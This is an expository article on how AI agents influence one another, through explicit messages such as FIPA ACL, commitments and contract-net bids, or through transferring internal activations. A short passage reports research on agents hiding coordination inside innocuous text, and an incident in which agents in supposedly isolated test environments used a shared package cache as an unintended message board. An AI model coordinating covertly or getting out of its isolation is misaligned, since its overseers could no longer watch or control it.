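# Explicit messages and activation signalling between AI agents

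## Two ways for one agent to influence another

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or machines that work on connected tasks and affect one another's behaviour, such as a fleet of delivery robots, or a set of language models in which one plans a piece of software and others write and check it. One agent can influence another in two ways. It can send a message, such as "I can deliver by noon", which the other agent parses and acts on. Or it can directly change the other agent's internal state, much as a nerve cell makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Both methods have a long history in computing, and the choice between them has become practical again since researchers began to let language models pass one another their internal numbers instead of text.

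### Agents, channels and protocols

In most of the literature, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) accordingly defines the environment as the external world that agents can sense and act upon. In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky used the word "agent" for something much smaller. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes Minsky's agent as any component of a mental process that is simple enough to understand, on the scale of a subroutine. An agent that small could not read a sentence, which largely determines how it can communicate.

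An agent's internal state is everything stored inside it that helps determine what it will do next, such as a program's variables or the vectors a language model has computed so far. A channel is anything through which one agent's activity can affect another, such as a network link, a wire or a shared file. A message is a discrete item that travels over a channel. A protocol is an agreement about messages, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formats, semantics and patterns of exchange as the things it covers. For example, a rule that every offer must state a price in euros, and that an acceptance may only follow an offer, is a small protocol.

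### How a language model gets from tokens to the next token

Much of the recent work on direct influence consists of transferring parts of one language model's internal state to another. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of that work, gives definitions that fit most of the methods.

A model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 30,000 to 130,000 entries. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of *d* numbers that represents it. In the models Liu discusses, *d* is typically 4,096 or more. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one, which is the token's hidden state at that layer.

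Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. The layer uses each token's vector to compute three more: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of every token up to and including *i* and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector of *i*. In "the robot dropped the parcel because it was wet", this can add information about the parcel to the vector for "it". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer begins.

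After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the input and repeats the procedure. If "left" had a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the text will contain only the word that was drawn and will not show how close the probabilities were.

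The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Liu separates the cache's use into prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache, and decoding, when it produces one token at a time and each token adds one entry per layer. The cache contains whatever the model can still look up about the text so far, so a compatible model that receives a copy can continue as if it had processed the text itself.

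### The dividing test

One agent influences another either by sending an explicit message, which the receiver interprets, or by activation signalling, which changes the receiver's state directly. An explicit message is a discrete item in a form both agents can parse, with a meaning fixed independently of either agent's internals. Agent communication languages, which are published standards for such messages, are the purest example. In activation signalling, one agent sets, raises or lowers part of another's internal state.

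Explicit messages and activation signals both change the receiver's internal state, but they differ in which agent computes the numbers that make up the new state. When a language model reads "the bridge is closed", it computes new hidden states and cache entries from the words, using its own embedding table and layers. A model with different weights would compute quite different numbers from the same sentence and could still act on the same fact. In activation signalling, the sender supplies the numbers, which would probably have a different effect, or no useful one, in a model with different weights.

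One way to apply the test is to replace the receiver with a differently built agent that follows the same public conventions. If the item still works, its meaning lay outside the agents.

However, public meanings vary in precision, and "four euros" is more precise than "soon". *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) traces how the task of fixing meaning has moved over three decades from the platforms on which agents ran, to annotations in the data, to the learned model that reads the data. Two language models may well interpret "soon" differently. The word still passes the test for an explicit message, because both models learned it from usage that neither controls, but its vagueness makes it a poor one.

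Programmers made much the same distinction in the 1970s. Carl Hewitt's "Actors" were programs that solved problems by exchanging messages. Singh quotes him saying that message passing made several things unnecessary, including "assignments of values to the internal variables of other procedures", which Hewitt considered a gain in order and clarity. Minsky, by contrast, thought his agents were too simple to share a language and wanted to "bypass the need for dispersed but consistent symbol definitions", so he let them activate one another through connections he called K-lines.

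### Hard cases

Agents that share a blackboard influence one another through explicit messages, although the blackboard resembles common internal state in that every agent writes to it and every agent's behaviour depends on it. The design became well known through Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes independent modules that each pair a condition with an action and communicate through a global database. Each entry on this blackboard is a hypothesis about part of the utterance, with a label from a set that belongs to its level (the word FLYING, the syllable ING), time coordinates and a credibility rating. A new entry is not addressed to any particular module, but it may satisfy another module's condition and so trigger it. The entries are explicit messages because their labels come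 from a fixed list, and an engineer could rewrite any module from scratch without changing the others, provided the new one read the same labels.

Han and Zhang's system does the same with language models. Each selected agent receives the entire board as its prompt and writes its output back to the board, and the agents have no other contact. The control unit, a language model that decides which agents run in each round, is harder to classify. The agent it selects starts running without having to interpret any message about the selection, so this step is closer to activation signalling, while the content of the board is explicit.

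A trail left in the environment fits the two categories worst. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest without instructions from anyone. Theraulaz and Bonabeau summarise the mechanism in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*. A certain configuration of the nest triggers a building action, which changes the configuration and so triggers the next action, by the same termite or another. To show how little understanding this takes, they describe an experiment on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages. When the funnel was well advanced, the experimenter made a round hole in its neck. The hole resembled the one that normally starts construction, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first.

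Stigmergy of this sort, in which an insect responds to a hole in some mud, is neither explicit messaging nor activation signalling. The hole has no meaning by convention, and each insect responds through its own senses, without another insect acting directly on its nervous system. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) reports a general analysis by the theorist Francis Heylighen into four parts: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a rule that links traces to later actions. The trace needs no agreed meaning because the rule is inside the receiver.

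Traces between language models differ in that they usually consist of words. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a key-value store (a list of named entries) that each agent's prompt presented as its own scratch space. Two of the agents held halves of one problem, and no prompt mentioned other agents. In one run, the first agent had to find C_B, the digit sum of 861298, and report C_A times C_B, but it lacked the number needed to compute C_A. The second had to find C_A, the digit sum of 659838, and lacked C_B. Both listed the store and found it empty. Each saved its own digit sum, 34 for the first and 39 for the second, under the symbol from its task. Each then listed the store again, saw an unfamiliar key with the name it needed, read it, and submitted 1326.

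The agents could get that answer only through the shared store. In two independently built versions of the experiment, they jointly succeeded in 49 and 47 of 50 runs, but in none when the researchers gave each agent a private store with an identical interface. The behaviour also depended on one clause in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. For one model, GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs with the clause, but in only 1 run without it.

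The entry "C_B = 34" has almost everything an explicit message needs. Both agents can parse it, and the task text gives the symbol the same meaning for both. But it lacks a sender in the full sense, because the first agent's recorded reason for writing it was to save an intermediate result. In the same run, the two remaining agents used one name for two different things. Each had a different number sequence to continue, and both saved their result as "eighth_term", so the second entry overwrote the first. One agent then found 77 where it had written 52, judged the stored value incorrect, and submitted 52.

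A market price is partly an explicit message and partly a trail. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, treated the price system as a mechanism for communicating information. In his example, which Dourado retells in a commentary of the same title, someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises, and people everywhere use less tin without learning why. A posted price is an explicit message, because "so much money for so much tin" means the same to any buyer, but it leaves out every reason behind the number. The way a purchase nudges the price up is closer to a trail, because the buyer wanted tin and wasn't trying to tell anyone anything. Computer scientists have borrowed the price system because prices convey so little. Wellman (1993), in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, allocated resources among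 programs by computing the equilibrium of an artificial economy, on the ground that prices can, under certain conditions, decentralise decisions with minimal communication.

A structured tool call is easier to classify. A language model that needs a flight time or a database record writes out the name of a tool and its arguments in a set format. Petrova and colleagues date the standard forms to OpenAI's function calling of June 2023, which worked within one company's interface, and to Anthropic's Model Context Protocol of November 2024, which works across vendors. The call is explicit even when its only purpose is to alter the receiver's state. If an agent sends a robot the command to set its speed to zero, the robot's software parses the command and can reject it as malformed or unauthorised. However, an explicit call could still contain activation signalling if its argument were a few thousand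 raw activation values.

The last case, an averaged word embedding, lies almost on the line between explicit messages and activation signalling. Liu describes a method called CIPHER in which the sending model, instead of drawing a single token, weights the embedding of every token in the vocabulary by the probability it gave that token and passes on the sum. With the probabilities above, the receiver gets 0.6 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.4 times that of "right". If the sender put all the weight on one word, the vector would be that word's entry in the embedding table and the exchange would amount to ordinary text, but the mixture corresponds to no word. An observer who has the table generally can't recover the probabilities either, because the vocabulary has many more entries than the vector has numbers, so many different mixtures give the same vector. Recovery is realistic only when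 a few words hold nearly all the weight. The vector goes straight into the receiver's first layer and is useful only to a model with the same or a matching table, so the method counts as activation signalling, though in its mildest form.

### Readable is not the same as explicit, nor implicit the same as secret

People can read many explicit messages, but whether a message is explicit depends on the agents. A robot that reports a battery level of twelve per cent as the byte 00001100 sends an explicit message if there is a published rule for reading the byte, although few people would recognise it. An encrypted order is also explicit for any receiver with the key. An activation vector remains an activation signal even though a researcher with the right tools can sometimes list the words nearest to it and get a fair idea of its content.

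"Implicit" causes more confusion, because authors use it to mean different things. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of agents that learn by trial and error, classifies stigmergy as "implicit communication", meaning communication without a dedicated means of sending. The term activation signalling avoids that ambiguity. Implicit does not mean hidden in either sense. Nobody concealed anything in the arithmetic experiment, and anyone with access to the store could have listed its keys. A laboratory can also save every vector that passes between two models.

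Explicit messages can be covert. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite research on agents that hide coordination inside innocuous text, an ability that was limited in the models of 2024 but rose with their general capability. They also describe a July 2026 incident in which agents exchanged undisguised messages through a channel nobody had intended. The agents, in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another, turned part of a shared package cache into a message board. An investigation counted roughly 1,200 agents on it.

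### One parcel and three robots

A small task makes the two kinds of influence easier to compare. A dispatcher has one parcel and three delivery robots, A, B and C, which would need 7, 4 and 9 minutes of driving time to deliver it. Each robot can calculate its own driving time from its position but has no access to the other two figures, and the dispatcher starts with none of the three. Exactly one robot must set out with the parcel, and it should be the one with the shortest driving time. The fleet's owner may ask the next day why that robot went.

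A dispatcher that uses explicit messages has to obtain the costs in a form it can parse and then tell a robot to go. Without explicit messages, the costs have to affect the robots' internal states so that only one robot ends up moving.

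## Messages with a published meaning

Robot B can tell the dispatcher that it needs 4 minutes only if both attach the same meaning to the message. Researchers and standards bodies have tried to guarantee this by publishing the meaning of each type of message in advance, so that programmers who have never met can build agents that understand one another. They took their main idea from the philosophy of language.

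### Speech acts

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often use sentences to do something rather than to describe something. Someone who says "I promise to come" makes a promise by saying so. Austin distinguished the words a speaker says, the act the speaker performs by saying them, and the effect on the listener. If a dispatcher says "Take parcel 17", the act is a request and the intended effect is that a robot takes the parcel, but the dispatcher has made the request even if no robot responds.

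John Searle developed the theory in *Speech Acts* (1969). He separated the force of an utterance from its content, so that "Robot B will deliver the parcel", "Will robot B deliver the parcel?" and "Robot B, deliver the parcel" have the same content but different forces. He later sorted speech acts into five kinds. With a representative, such as a report, the speaker claims that something is the case. A directive, such as an order, is an attempt to make the hearer do something, while a commissive, such as a promise, binds the speaker to do something later. Expressives, such as thanks, convey how the speaker feels, and declarations change an institutional state, as when an auctioneer closes the bidding. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses these five kinds to classify the free-form dialogue of language models playing the game Among Us.

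The theory appealed to software designers because it let them standardise a short list of acts without restricting the content of messages. If an agent can identify a message as a question, it can determine that it should answer, whatever the question is about.

### From KQML to FIPA

The first prominent language of this kind was KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which came out of a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA in the early 1990s. Its designers viewed agents as homogeneous knowledge bases, according to *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025). In KQML, robot B could send `(tell :sender B :receiver dispatcher :content "minutes(B, parcel17, 4)")`. The word `tell` is the performative, which names the act a message performs, in this case reporting something in B's knowledge base. *CBCL* (2026) notes that the set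 of performatives was explicitly open and communities could define new ones by agreement. In practice KQML split into dialects, and agents from different projects could not understand one another.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) tried to prevent this with a fixed library of acts, each defined in formal logic. Companies and universities founded FIPA in Switzerland in 1996, and its members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM, BT, Sun and Fujitsu. By January 2000 it had 56 members from 17 countries. Its language derives from ARCOL, which France Télécom developed for the dialogue system ARTIMIS and proposed for standardisation in its *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. The version that FIPA made a standard in December 2002 contains 22 acts.

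### One complete message

Suppose that the dispatcher has asked B for its driving time. In FIPA's agent communication language (FIPA ACL), B could answer as follows:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name robot-b)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name dispatcher))
  :content
    "((= (iota ?x (driving-minutes robot-b parcel-17 ?x)) 4))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology parcel-delivery
  :protocol fipa-query
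  :conversation-id dispatcher-42
  :in-reply-to query-3)
```

The *ACL Message Structure Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lists thirteen fields, and B's message uses nine of them. Only the performative, here `inform`, is mandatory. The `sender` is the agent that performs the act, and an agent may omit this field to stay anonymous. The `receiver` can be one agent or several. If B named three receivers, it would intend each of them to come to believe the content.

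The `content` is the proposition. The operator `iota` stands for "the one x such that", so the line means that the x which is robot B's driving time in minutes for parcel 17 equals 4. The `language` field gives the notation of the content, here FIPA's logical language SL, and the `ontology` field names the vocabulary that defines `driving-minutes` and `parcel-17`.

The remaining three fields place the message in a conversation. The `protocol` field names the rule for which messages may follow which, here a question followed by its answer. The dispatcher chose the `conversation-id` when it opened the exchange, and FIPA requires a globally unique value so that agents can keep simultaneous conversations apart. The `in-reply-to` field repeats the label that the dispatcher put on its question.

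B omitted four fields. The `encoding` field specifies how the content is encoded, which the message's outer envelope can also specify. The other three matter only to an agent that expects an answer: `reply-with` supplies a label for the replying agent to quote, `reply-by` sets a deadline, and `reply-to` directs the answer to a different agent.

FIPA published the meaning of `inform` but not of `driving-minutes`. If B counts the time from its present position and robot C counts it from the depot, both can send correct messages and the dispatcher will still compare times with different starting points. The ontology field is supposed to prevent this, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) judges that it "named the problem without solving it". *CBCL* cites the computer scientist Tom Gruber's condition for a shared ontology: agents must commit to a declared specification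 of the concepts they share, but need not represent knowledge internally in any particular form. Somebody still has to write that specification for each trade and persuade everyone to use it, and Minsky doubted that a system's parts could keep their symbols consistent at all.

### What "inform" means

FIPA (2002), in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines each act by two things. The feasibility preconditions (FP) must hold for the sender to perform the act, and the rational effect (RE) is the result for which a sender would choose it. For a sender *i*, a receiver *j* and a proposition φ, the definition of `inform` is:

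```
<i, inform (j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE:  B_j φ
```

`B_i φ` means that *i* believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that *j* either believes φ or believes that φ is false. `Uif_j φ` means that *j* is uncertain but leans one way or the other. The sender therefore believes the proposition and does not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe the proposition.

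The position of the negation sign means that the sender only has to lack the belief that the receiver has a view. It doesn't have to believe that the receiver has none, which would often require asking first. If B thinks that the dispatcher already leans towards 4 minutes, the right act is `confirm`, and if B thinks that the dispatcher believes or leans towards something false, it is `disconfirm`. These conditions keep the acts from overlapping but rule out some ordinary remarks. After a negotiation, B could not use `inform` to say "So, four minutes, then", because it believes that the dispatcher already knows.

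The rational effect is what the sender aims to achieve, and FIPA does not guarantee that it will occur. A receiver of `inform` may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then adopts the belief depends on how far it trusts the sender.

Several other acts reduce to `inform`. FIPA illustrates `agree` with an agent that is asked to deliver a box and agrees to do so at low priority. Formally, the agent informs the other that it intends to deliver the box once a stated condition holds. An agreement in FIPA ACL therefore reports what the sender intends when it sends the message, and a later change of mind doesn't make that report false.

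### The verification objection

Two computer scientists, Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh, attacked definitions of this kind in 1998. (This Singh is not the author of the essay on Minsky.) Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked for a semantics under which an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms. Applied to `inform`, the objection runs as follows:

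1. An agent that sends `inform` complies with the definition only if it believes the content and does not believe that the receiver already has a view on it.
2. An observer sees the agent's messages but not its beliefs.
3. Agents with different beliefs can send identical messages.
4. The observer therefore cannot tell from the messages whether the agent complied.
5. A standard for agents built by strangers is of use only if someone can test compliance with it.
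6. FIPA's definition therefore fails as such a standard.

Inspectors could not get round premise 2 by reading an agent's code, as Wooldridge (1999) explains in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*. They would have to prove that the program satisfies the specification "believes φ whenever it sends φ". This is an ordinary program verification problem, but nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to a program. If B's code contains a variable `eta` with the value 4, that might be B's belief about its driving time or a default that the programmer forgot to replace. FIPA made the inspector's task harder by allowing an agent's goals and intentions to exist only implicitly, in the "call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple Java program. A developer can then claim the right mental states for almost any program, and no test will refute the claim. Vieira, Moreira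 and colleagues, in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, count such references to mental states among the reasons it was so hard to give these languages a satisfactory semantics. FIPA conceded that conformance testing was "not a problem which has been solved".

Munindar Singh defended premise 5 on the practical ground that when an exchange between two companies' agents breaks down, someone has to be able to find out which agent broke the rules. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) goes further, claiming that a standard is not a standard if nobody can test compliance with it. That is slightly too strong, since an untestable definition can still guide the programmer who writes the sender. But such a definition gives no assurance to the receiver's owner, who is the person who needs it.

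The objection concerns only meaning. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, calls FIPA-style communication "machine-readable, verifiable, and reliable", which is a fair description of the messages' form. A parser can check whether a message has legal fields, and Wooldridge calls that sort of test trivial.

As a remedy, Wooldridge proposed in 1999 to replace belief with a kind of knowledge defined over the states of a program. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the agent's memory and position in its code are the same as now. B knows that its driving time is 4 minutes if the system can never reach a state in which B's memory and position in its code are the same but the driving time is different. A verifier can try to prove this from the code, but it needs every agent's code, which competing firms are unlikely to hand over. Knowledge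 in this sense also has to be true, so a robot that sincerely made a false statement because its map was outdated would violate the standard. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept, not as a serious candidate for a standard.

### Meaning as public commitment

Munindar Singh proposed defining messages by what they publicly commit the sender to, regardless of what the sender privately believes. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) gives the usual definition of a commitment, in which a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about a result (the consequent) if a condition (the antecedent) holds. Agents create, discharge, delegate or otherwise change commitments only by explicit communication.

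Suppose that at 12:00 B sends the dispatcher an offer: "If you hand me parcel 17, I will deliver it by 12:10." The message creates this commitment:

```
C(robot-b, dispatcher, handover of parcel 17, delivery by 12:10)
```

B does not have to deliver the parcel yet, because the antecedent is still false. At 12:02 the dispatcher hands over the parcel and both sides log the handover, which makes the commitment unconditional. If the scanner at the customer's door reports the parcel at 12:06, B has discharged its commitment. If 12:10 passes without such a report, B has violated it. Anyone with the log can reach the same verdict without knowing what B believed or intended. Without a deadline, if B had promised only to deliver the parcel "at some point", no finite log could prove a violation.

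The *Toolsuite* paper describes the same pattern in a sale. The seller's offer creates a conditional commitment to supply the goods. The buyer's acceptance turns that commitment into a duty and commits the buyer to pay. An assertion fits the pattern less naturally because it promises no action, but one can treat it as a commitment to the truth of what the sender said, so that the sender is answerable if it is false.

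By 2011 much of the field favoured this approach. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* reports agreement among its nine contributors that meaning in open systems must rest on social rather than mental concepts, and that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for specifying protocols in such systems. Several of the nine had developed commitment-based approaches themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches still define meaning by publicly observable state, such as which commitments agents have created or discharged.

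One difficulty with commitments is making them public. Chopra points out that messages in real systems can cross in transit, so each side sees a different history. If B withdraws its offer just as the dispatcher accepts it, the dispatcher may conclude that B is committed while B concludes that it is not. A commitment also cannot bind an agent that can deny having sent the message. *CoordX Types* (2026), which describes a type system for records that agents share, notes that neither the KQML paper nor FIPA's message specification defines how to authenticate a message. In its own design, software computes each obligation from the shared records, so an agent cannot create one by asserting that it exists.

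### A lying robot and a door sensor

Suppose that robot A needs 7 minutes but tells the dispatcher that it needs 3. This violates FIPA's definition of `inform`, because A does not believe what it said. The dispatcher cannot see that, however, and under the formal model an agent that observes an `inform` is entitled to believe that the preconditions held. A dispatcher that reasoned strictly by the model would therefore infer that A was sincere. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but places such cases outside the scope of the specification. That is a large omission for a language in which agents are supposed to negotiate. Jones and Artikis, two of the nine researchers, make the same complaint, arguing that a theory of communication has to cover competition and deceit as well as cooperation.

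Under commitments, A is answerable for its figure. If it collects the parcel at 12:02 and arrives at 12:09, the log shows that the figure was wrong. The dispatcher can't tell from the log whether A lied or met unexpected roadworks, but for many commercial purposes that doesn't matter. Some lies go undetected under both accounts. If B wants to avoid the work, it can claim to need 12 minutes. The dispatcher will then send A, and because B never drives the route, its claim is never tested. To detect the lie, the dispatcher would need separate evidence, such as a log of B's position. Jones and Artikis also doubt that commitment is a sufficient basis for meaning, although they accept that the basis must be social.

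Some agents have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. A switch on the depot door, for example, might send `inform` with the content "the door is open" whenever its contact closes. On a strict reading of FIPA's definition, every one of these messages is a violation. On a loose reading, the closed contact counts as a belief, and the switch complies even when dirt has jammed the contact and the door is shut. Nothing about the switch settles which reading is right. Wooldridge's definition avoids this ambiguity, because the switch knows that the door is open only if the contact can never close while the door is shut. With commitments, an observer can compare the message with the door and needs no theory of the switch. However, someone must be responsible for the commitment, and a switch cannot pay for a stolen parcel, so the debtor has to be its owner. FIPA's definition is harder to apply to language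 models than to the switch, because researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs, but an observer can check a model's promise to deliver by noon without settling that question.

### Why FIPA's standards did not spread

FIPA's Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005, and the IEEE, an engineering association, set up a standards committee in its place. Several software platforms implemented FIPA ACL, including the widely used toolkit JADE. Academics adopted FIPA ACL as a common reference, but the commercial support FIPA's founders expected never came.

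No single cause stands out, and the verification objection alone can hardly explain it, since companies adopt plenty of standards that lack formal semantics. The loose connection between the definitions and the software probably mattered more. FIPA warned developers that using its language without an interaction protocol was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". Most systems could therefore just follow a fixed order of messages, without any agent reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Developers who used FIPA ACL this way adopted its notation and ontologies but got little from its logic. Two companies that used it still had to agree separately on the vocabulary of their trade.

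Labrou, who worked on KQML's semantics, and two colleagues, Finin and Peng, described a further problem in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (1999). They wrote that disputes about semantics had monopolised the debate at the expense of practical issues that developers needed to resolve soon, including how agents find, name and authenticate one another.

*Coral Protocol* (2025), which proposes a rival infrastructure, adds that developers of language-model agents often prefer lightweight JSON (a plain text format for structured data) or natural language to KQML's and FIPA's logical formats. That helps to explain why nobody revived FIPA ACL after 2022, but not why it had failed by 2005. Language models did remove the need to agree on a vocabulary in advance, because they can usually interpret a message without one. Newer protocols such as A2A and MCP rely on this, and *A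 Layered Protocol Architecture* objects that they standardise how messages are packaged but leave the receiving model to guess what the contents mean.

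## How messages carry negotiation and joint planning

Agents need several messages that depend on one another to settle who delivers a parcel or how two robots will move a crate together. A robot that reports its driving time, for example, has not yet agreed to make the delivery. Agents negotiate when they prefer different outcomes and have to settle on one, so each must be able to propose a specific agreement and to accept or answer a specific proposal from the other. In joint planning, the agents want the same outcome and have to decide who will do what, when and with which equipment. This requires messages that can describe future actions and change the plan when one of the agents learns something new.

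### The parcel and the contract net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) specified a set of messages that the processors, or nodes, of a network can use to distribute tasks among themselves. A node with a task to give away is its manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. Any node can take either role. A contractor that splits its task and passes on the parts becomes the manager of those parts.

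In the parcel example, the dispatcher is the manager. At 12:00 it broadcasts an announcement:

```
To:       all robots
From:     dispatcher
Type:     TASK ANNOUNCEMENT
Contract: parcel-17
Task abstraction:           deliver one parcel from the depot to Mill Lane
Eligibility specification:  must have free cargo space
Bid specification:          driving minutes
Expiration time:            12:01
```

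The task abstraction is a short description that lets a robot rank this job against others on offer. A robot that fails the eligibility specification stays silent, which saves the dispatcher from reading a useless bid. The bid specification makes the bids comparable, since every robot has to answer in driving minutes, and the expiration time is the deadline for bids. A bidder can also ask for something it would need if it won. B has never been to Mill Lane, so it asks for the door code. The whole exchange then takes six messages, all with the contract name `parcel-17`:

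| Time | From | To | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | dispatcher | all robots | announcement | as above |
| 12:00 | A | dispatcher | bid | 7 minutes |
| 12:00 | B | dispatcher | bid | 4 minutes, requires door code |
| 12:00 | C | dispatcher | bid | 9 minutes |
| 12:01 | dispatcher | B | award | address and door code |
| 12:06 | B | dispatcher | final report | delivered at 12:06 |

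The dispatcher gets the best robot only because it waits for the deadline. Smith let a manager award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrived, which shortened the average negotiation. If the dispatcher accepted the first bid under ten minutes and A bid first, A would get the parcel and the customer would wait three minutes longer than necessary.

If the fleet's owner asks the next day why B went, the record gives most of the answer. It shows that the dispatcher invited all three robots on the same terms, what each robot claimed, that B claimed the shortest time, that the dispatcher chose B, and that B reported the delivery. It doesn't contain the dispatcher's rule for ranking the bids, because in Smith's design that rule is a procedure inside the manager. A dispatcher that favoured B for some other reason would have left the same six messages. A few hundred records in which the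 lowest bid always won would make that explanation unlikely, but one record can't rule it out. The driving times in the record are also only the robots' claims.

A missing bid is harder to interpret than a high one. If C had not answered, it might have been full, busy with another parcel, or broken, or it might have ranked another job higher. Smith dealt with this by letting a manager demand an immediate response, in which a node can report that it is busy or ineligible, or that it ranked the task low. The manager can then wait, loosen its conditions or announce the task again later.

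Smith also made bids binding, so a robot cannot refuse a parcel it has bid for. Allowing refusals would have required at least one extra acknowledgement per transaction, and he wanted to keep traffic low. For the same reason, he did not have managers notify the losers. The disadvantage of binding bids is that a node with several bids open may win more than one contract, which it then queues in the order they arrive. If B had won parcel 16 a moment earlier, it would deliver that one first, and its figure of 4 minutes for parcel 17 would no longer be accurate. A modern network could easily carry the extra acknowledgement for three robots.

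Smith called this exchange a negotiation because both sides choose. In his example, a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic, each sensor node bids to the nearest manager to keep communication easy, while each manager picks sensors that are well spread over its area. However, one designer built all the nodes, and none gains by misleading another. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, distinguish such systems from those whose agents have different designers. A single designer can impose cooperative behaviour. If rival firms owned the three robots and earned a fee per delivery, A's owner might well program it to bid 3. The dispatcher would then need rules that work even when every agent acts in its own interest.

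### Bargaining by concession

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin formalised a familiar way of bargaining, in which each side starts with the deal it likes best and gradually gives ground. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) sets out the rules for two agents. The agents negotiate over a finite list of deals, each of which has a value for each agent. Failure to agree is worth 0 to both. In every round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, each agent either repeats its last proposal or concedes by proposing a deal that is worth more to the other agent. They reach an agreement when one agent values the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation fails. The negotiation must eventually end, because the list is finite and every concession improves the offer to the other side.

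These rules do not determine who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed an answer in 1930, based on how much each side would risk by holding out:

```
risk = (value of own offer − value of other's offer) / value of own offer
```

An agent's risk is what it would lose by accepting the other's offer, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. It measures both losses by its own preferences. The agent with the lower risk concedes just enough that the other will have to concede next.

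Suppose that there are four deals, worth (10,2), (8,5), (6,7) and (4,8), where the first number is the value to agent 1 and the second the value to agent 2. Each agent opens with its favourite:

| Round | Agent 1 offers | Agent 2 offers | Risk of agent 1 | Risk of agent 2 | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10,2) | (4,8) | (10−4)/10 = 0.60 | (8−2)/8 = 0.75 | agent 1 |
| 2 | (8,5) | (4,8) | (8−4)/8 = 0.50 | (8−5)/8 = 0.38 | agent 2 |
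| 3 | (8,5) | (6,7) | (8−6)/8 = 0.25 | (7−5)/7 = 0.29 | agent 1 |
| 4 | (6,7) | (6,7) | | | agreement |

The economist John Harsanyi showed why a rational agent might follow this rule. In round 1, agent 1 can accept the other's offer and get 4 for certain, or hold out for 10 and get nothing if agent 2 refuses. Holding out is the better choice only if the probability of a refusal is below 60 per cent. Agent 2's limit is 75 per cent, so agent 1 can tolerate less risk and concedes. Harsanyi derived the full rule from this calculation and a few further assumptions, including that both agents reason in the same way.

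The agents end up with (6,7) because it has the highest product. The four products are 20, 40, 42 and 32. If x₁ and x₂ are the two current offers, and u₁ and u₂ give their values to the two agents, agent 1 has the lower or equal risk when

```
1 − u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁)  ≤  1 − u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂)
```

Subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying out turns this into

```
u₁(x₁)·u₂(x₁)  ≤  u₁(x₂)·u₂(x₂)
```

The agent whose offer has the lower product therefore concedes, until one agent offers a deal with the highest product and the other accepts it. The values in the two middle deals both add up to 13, so the sum would not have separated them, but the product favours the more even one. The two agents also don't need to measure value in the same unit, because doubling all of one agent's values leaves its risk unchanged.

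Each message in this negotiation contains only the name of one of four deals. The agents need no arguments or explanations because they already know each other's values, which is a strong assumption. In the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) points out that an agent has to know what the other side values to make a concession. Checking a concession is easier because the receiver only needs to know its own values. An outsider who saw the offers but didn't know the values could not tell whether an agent had conceded.

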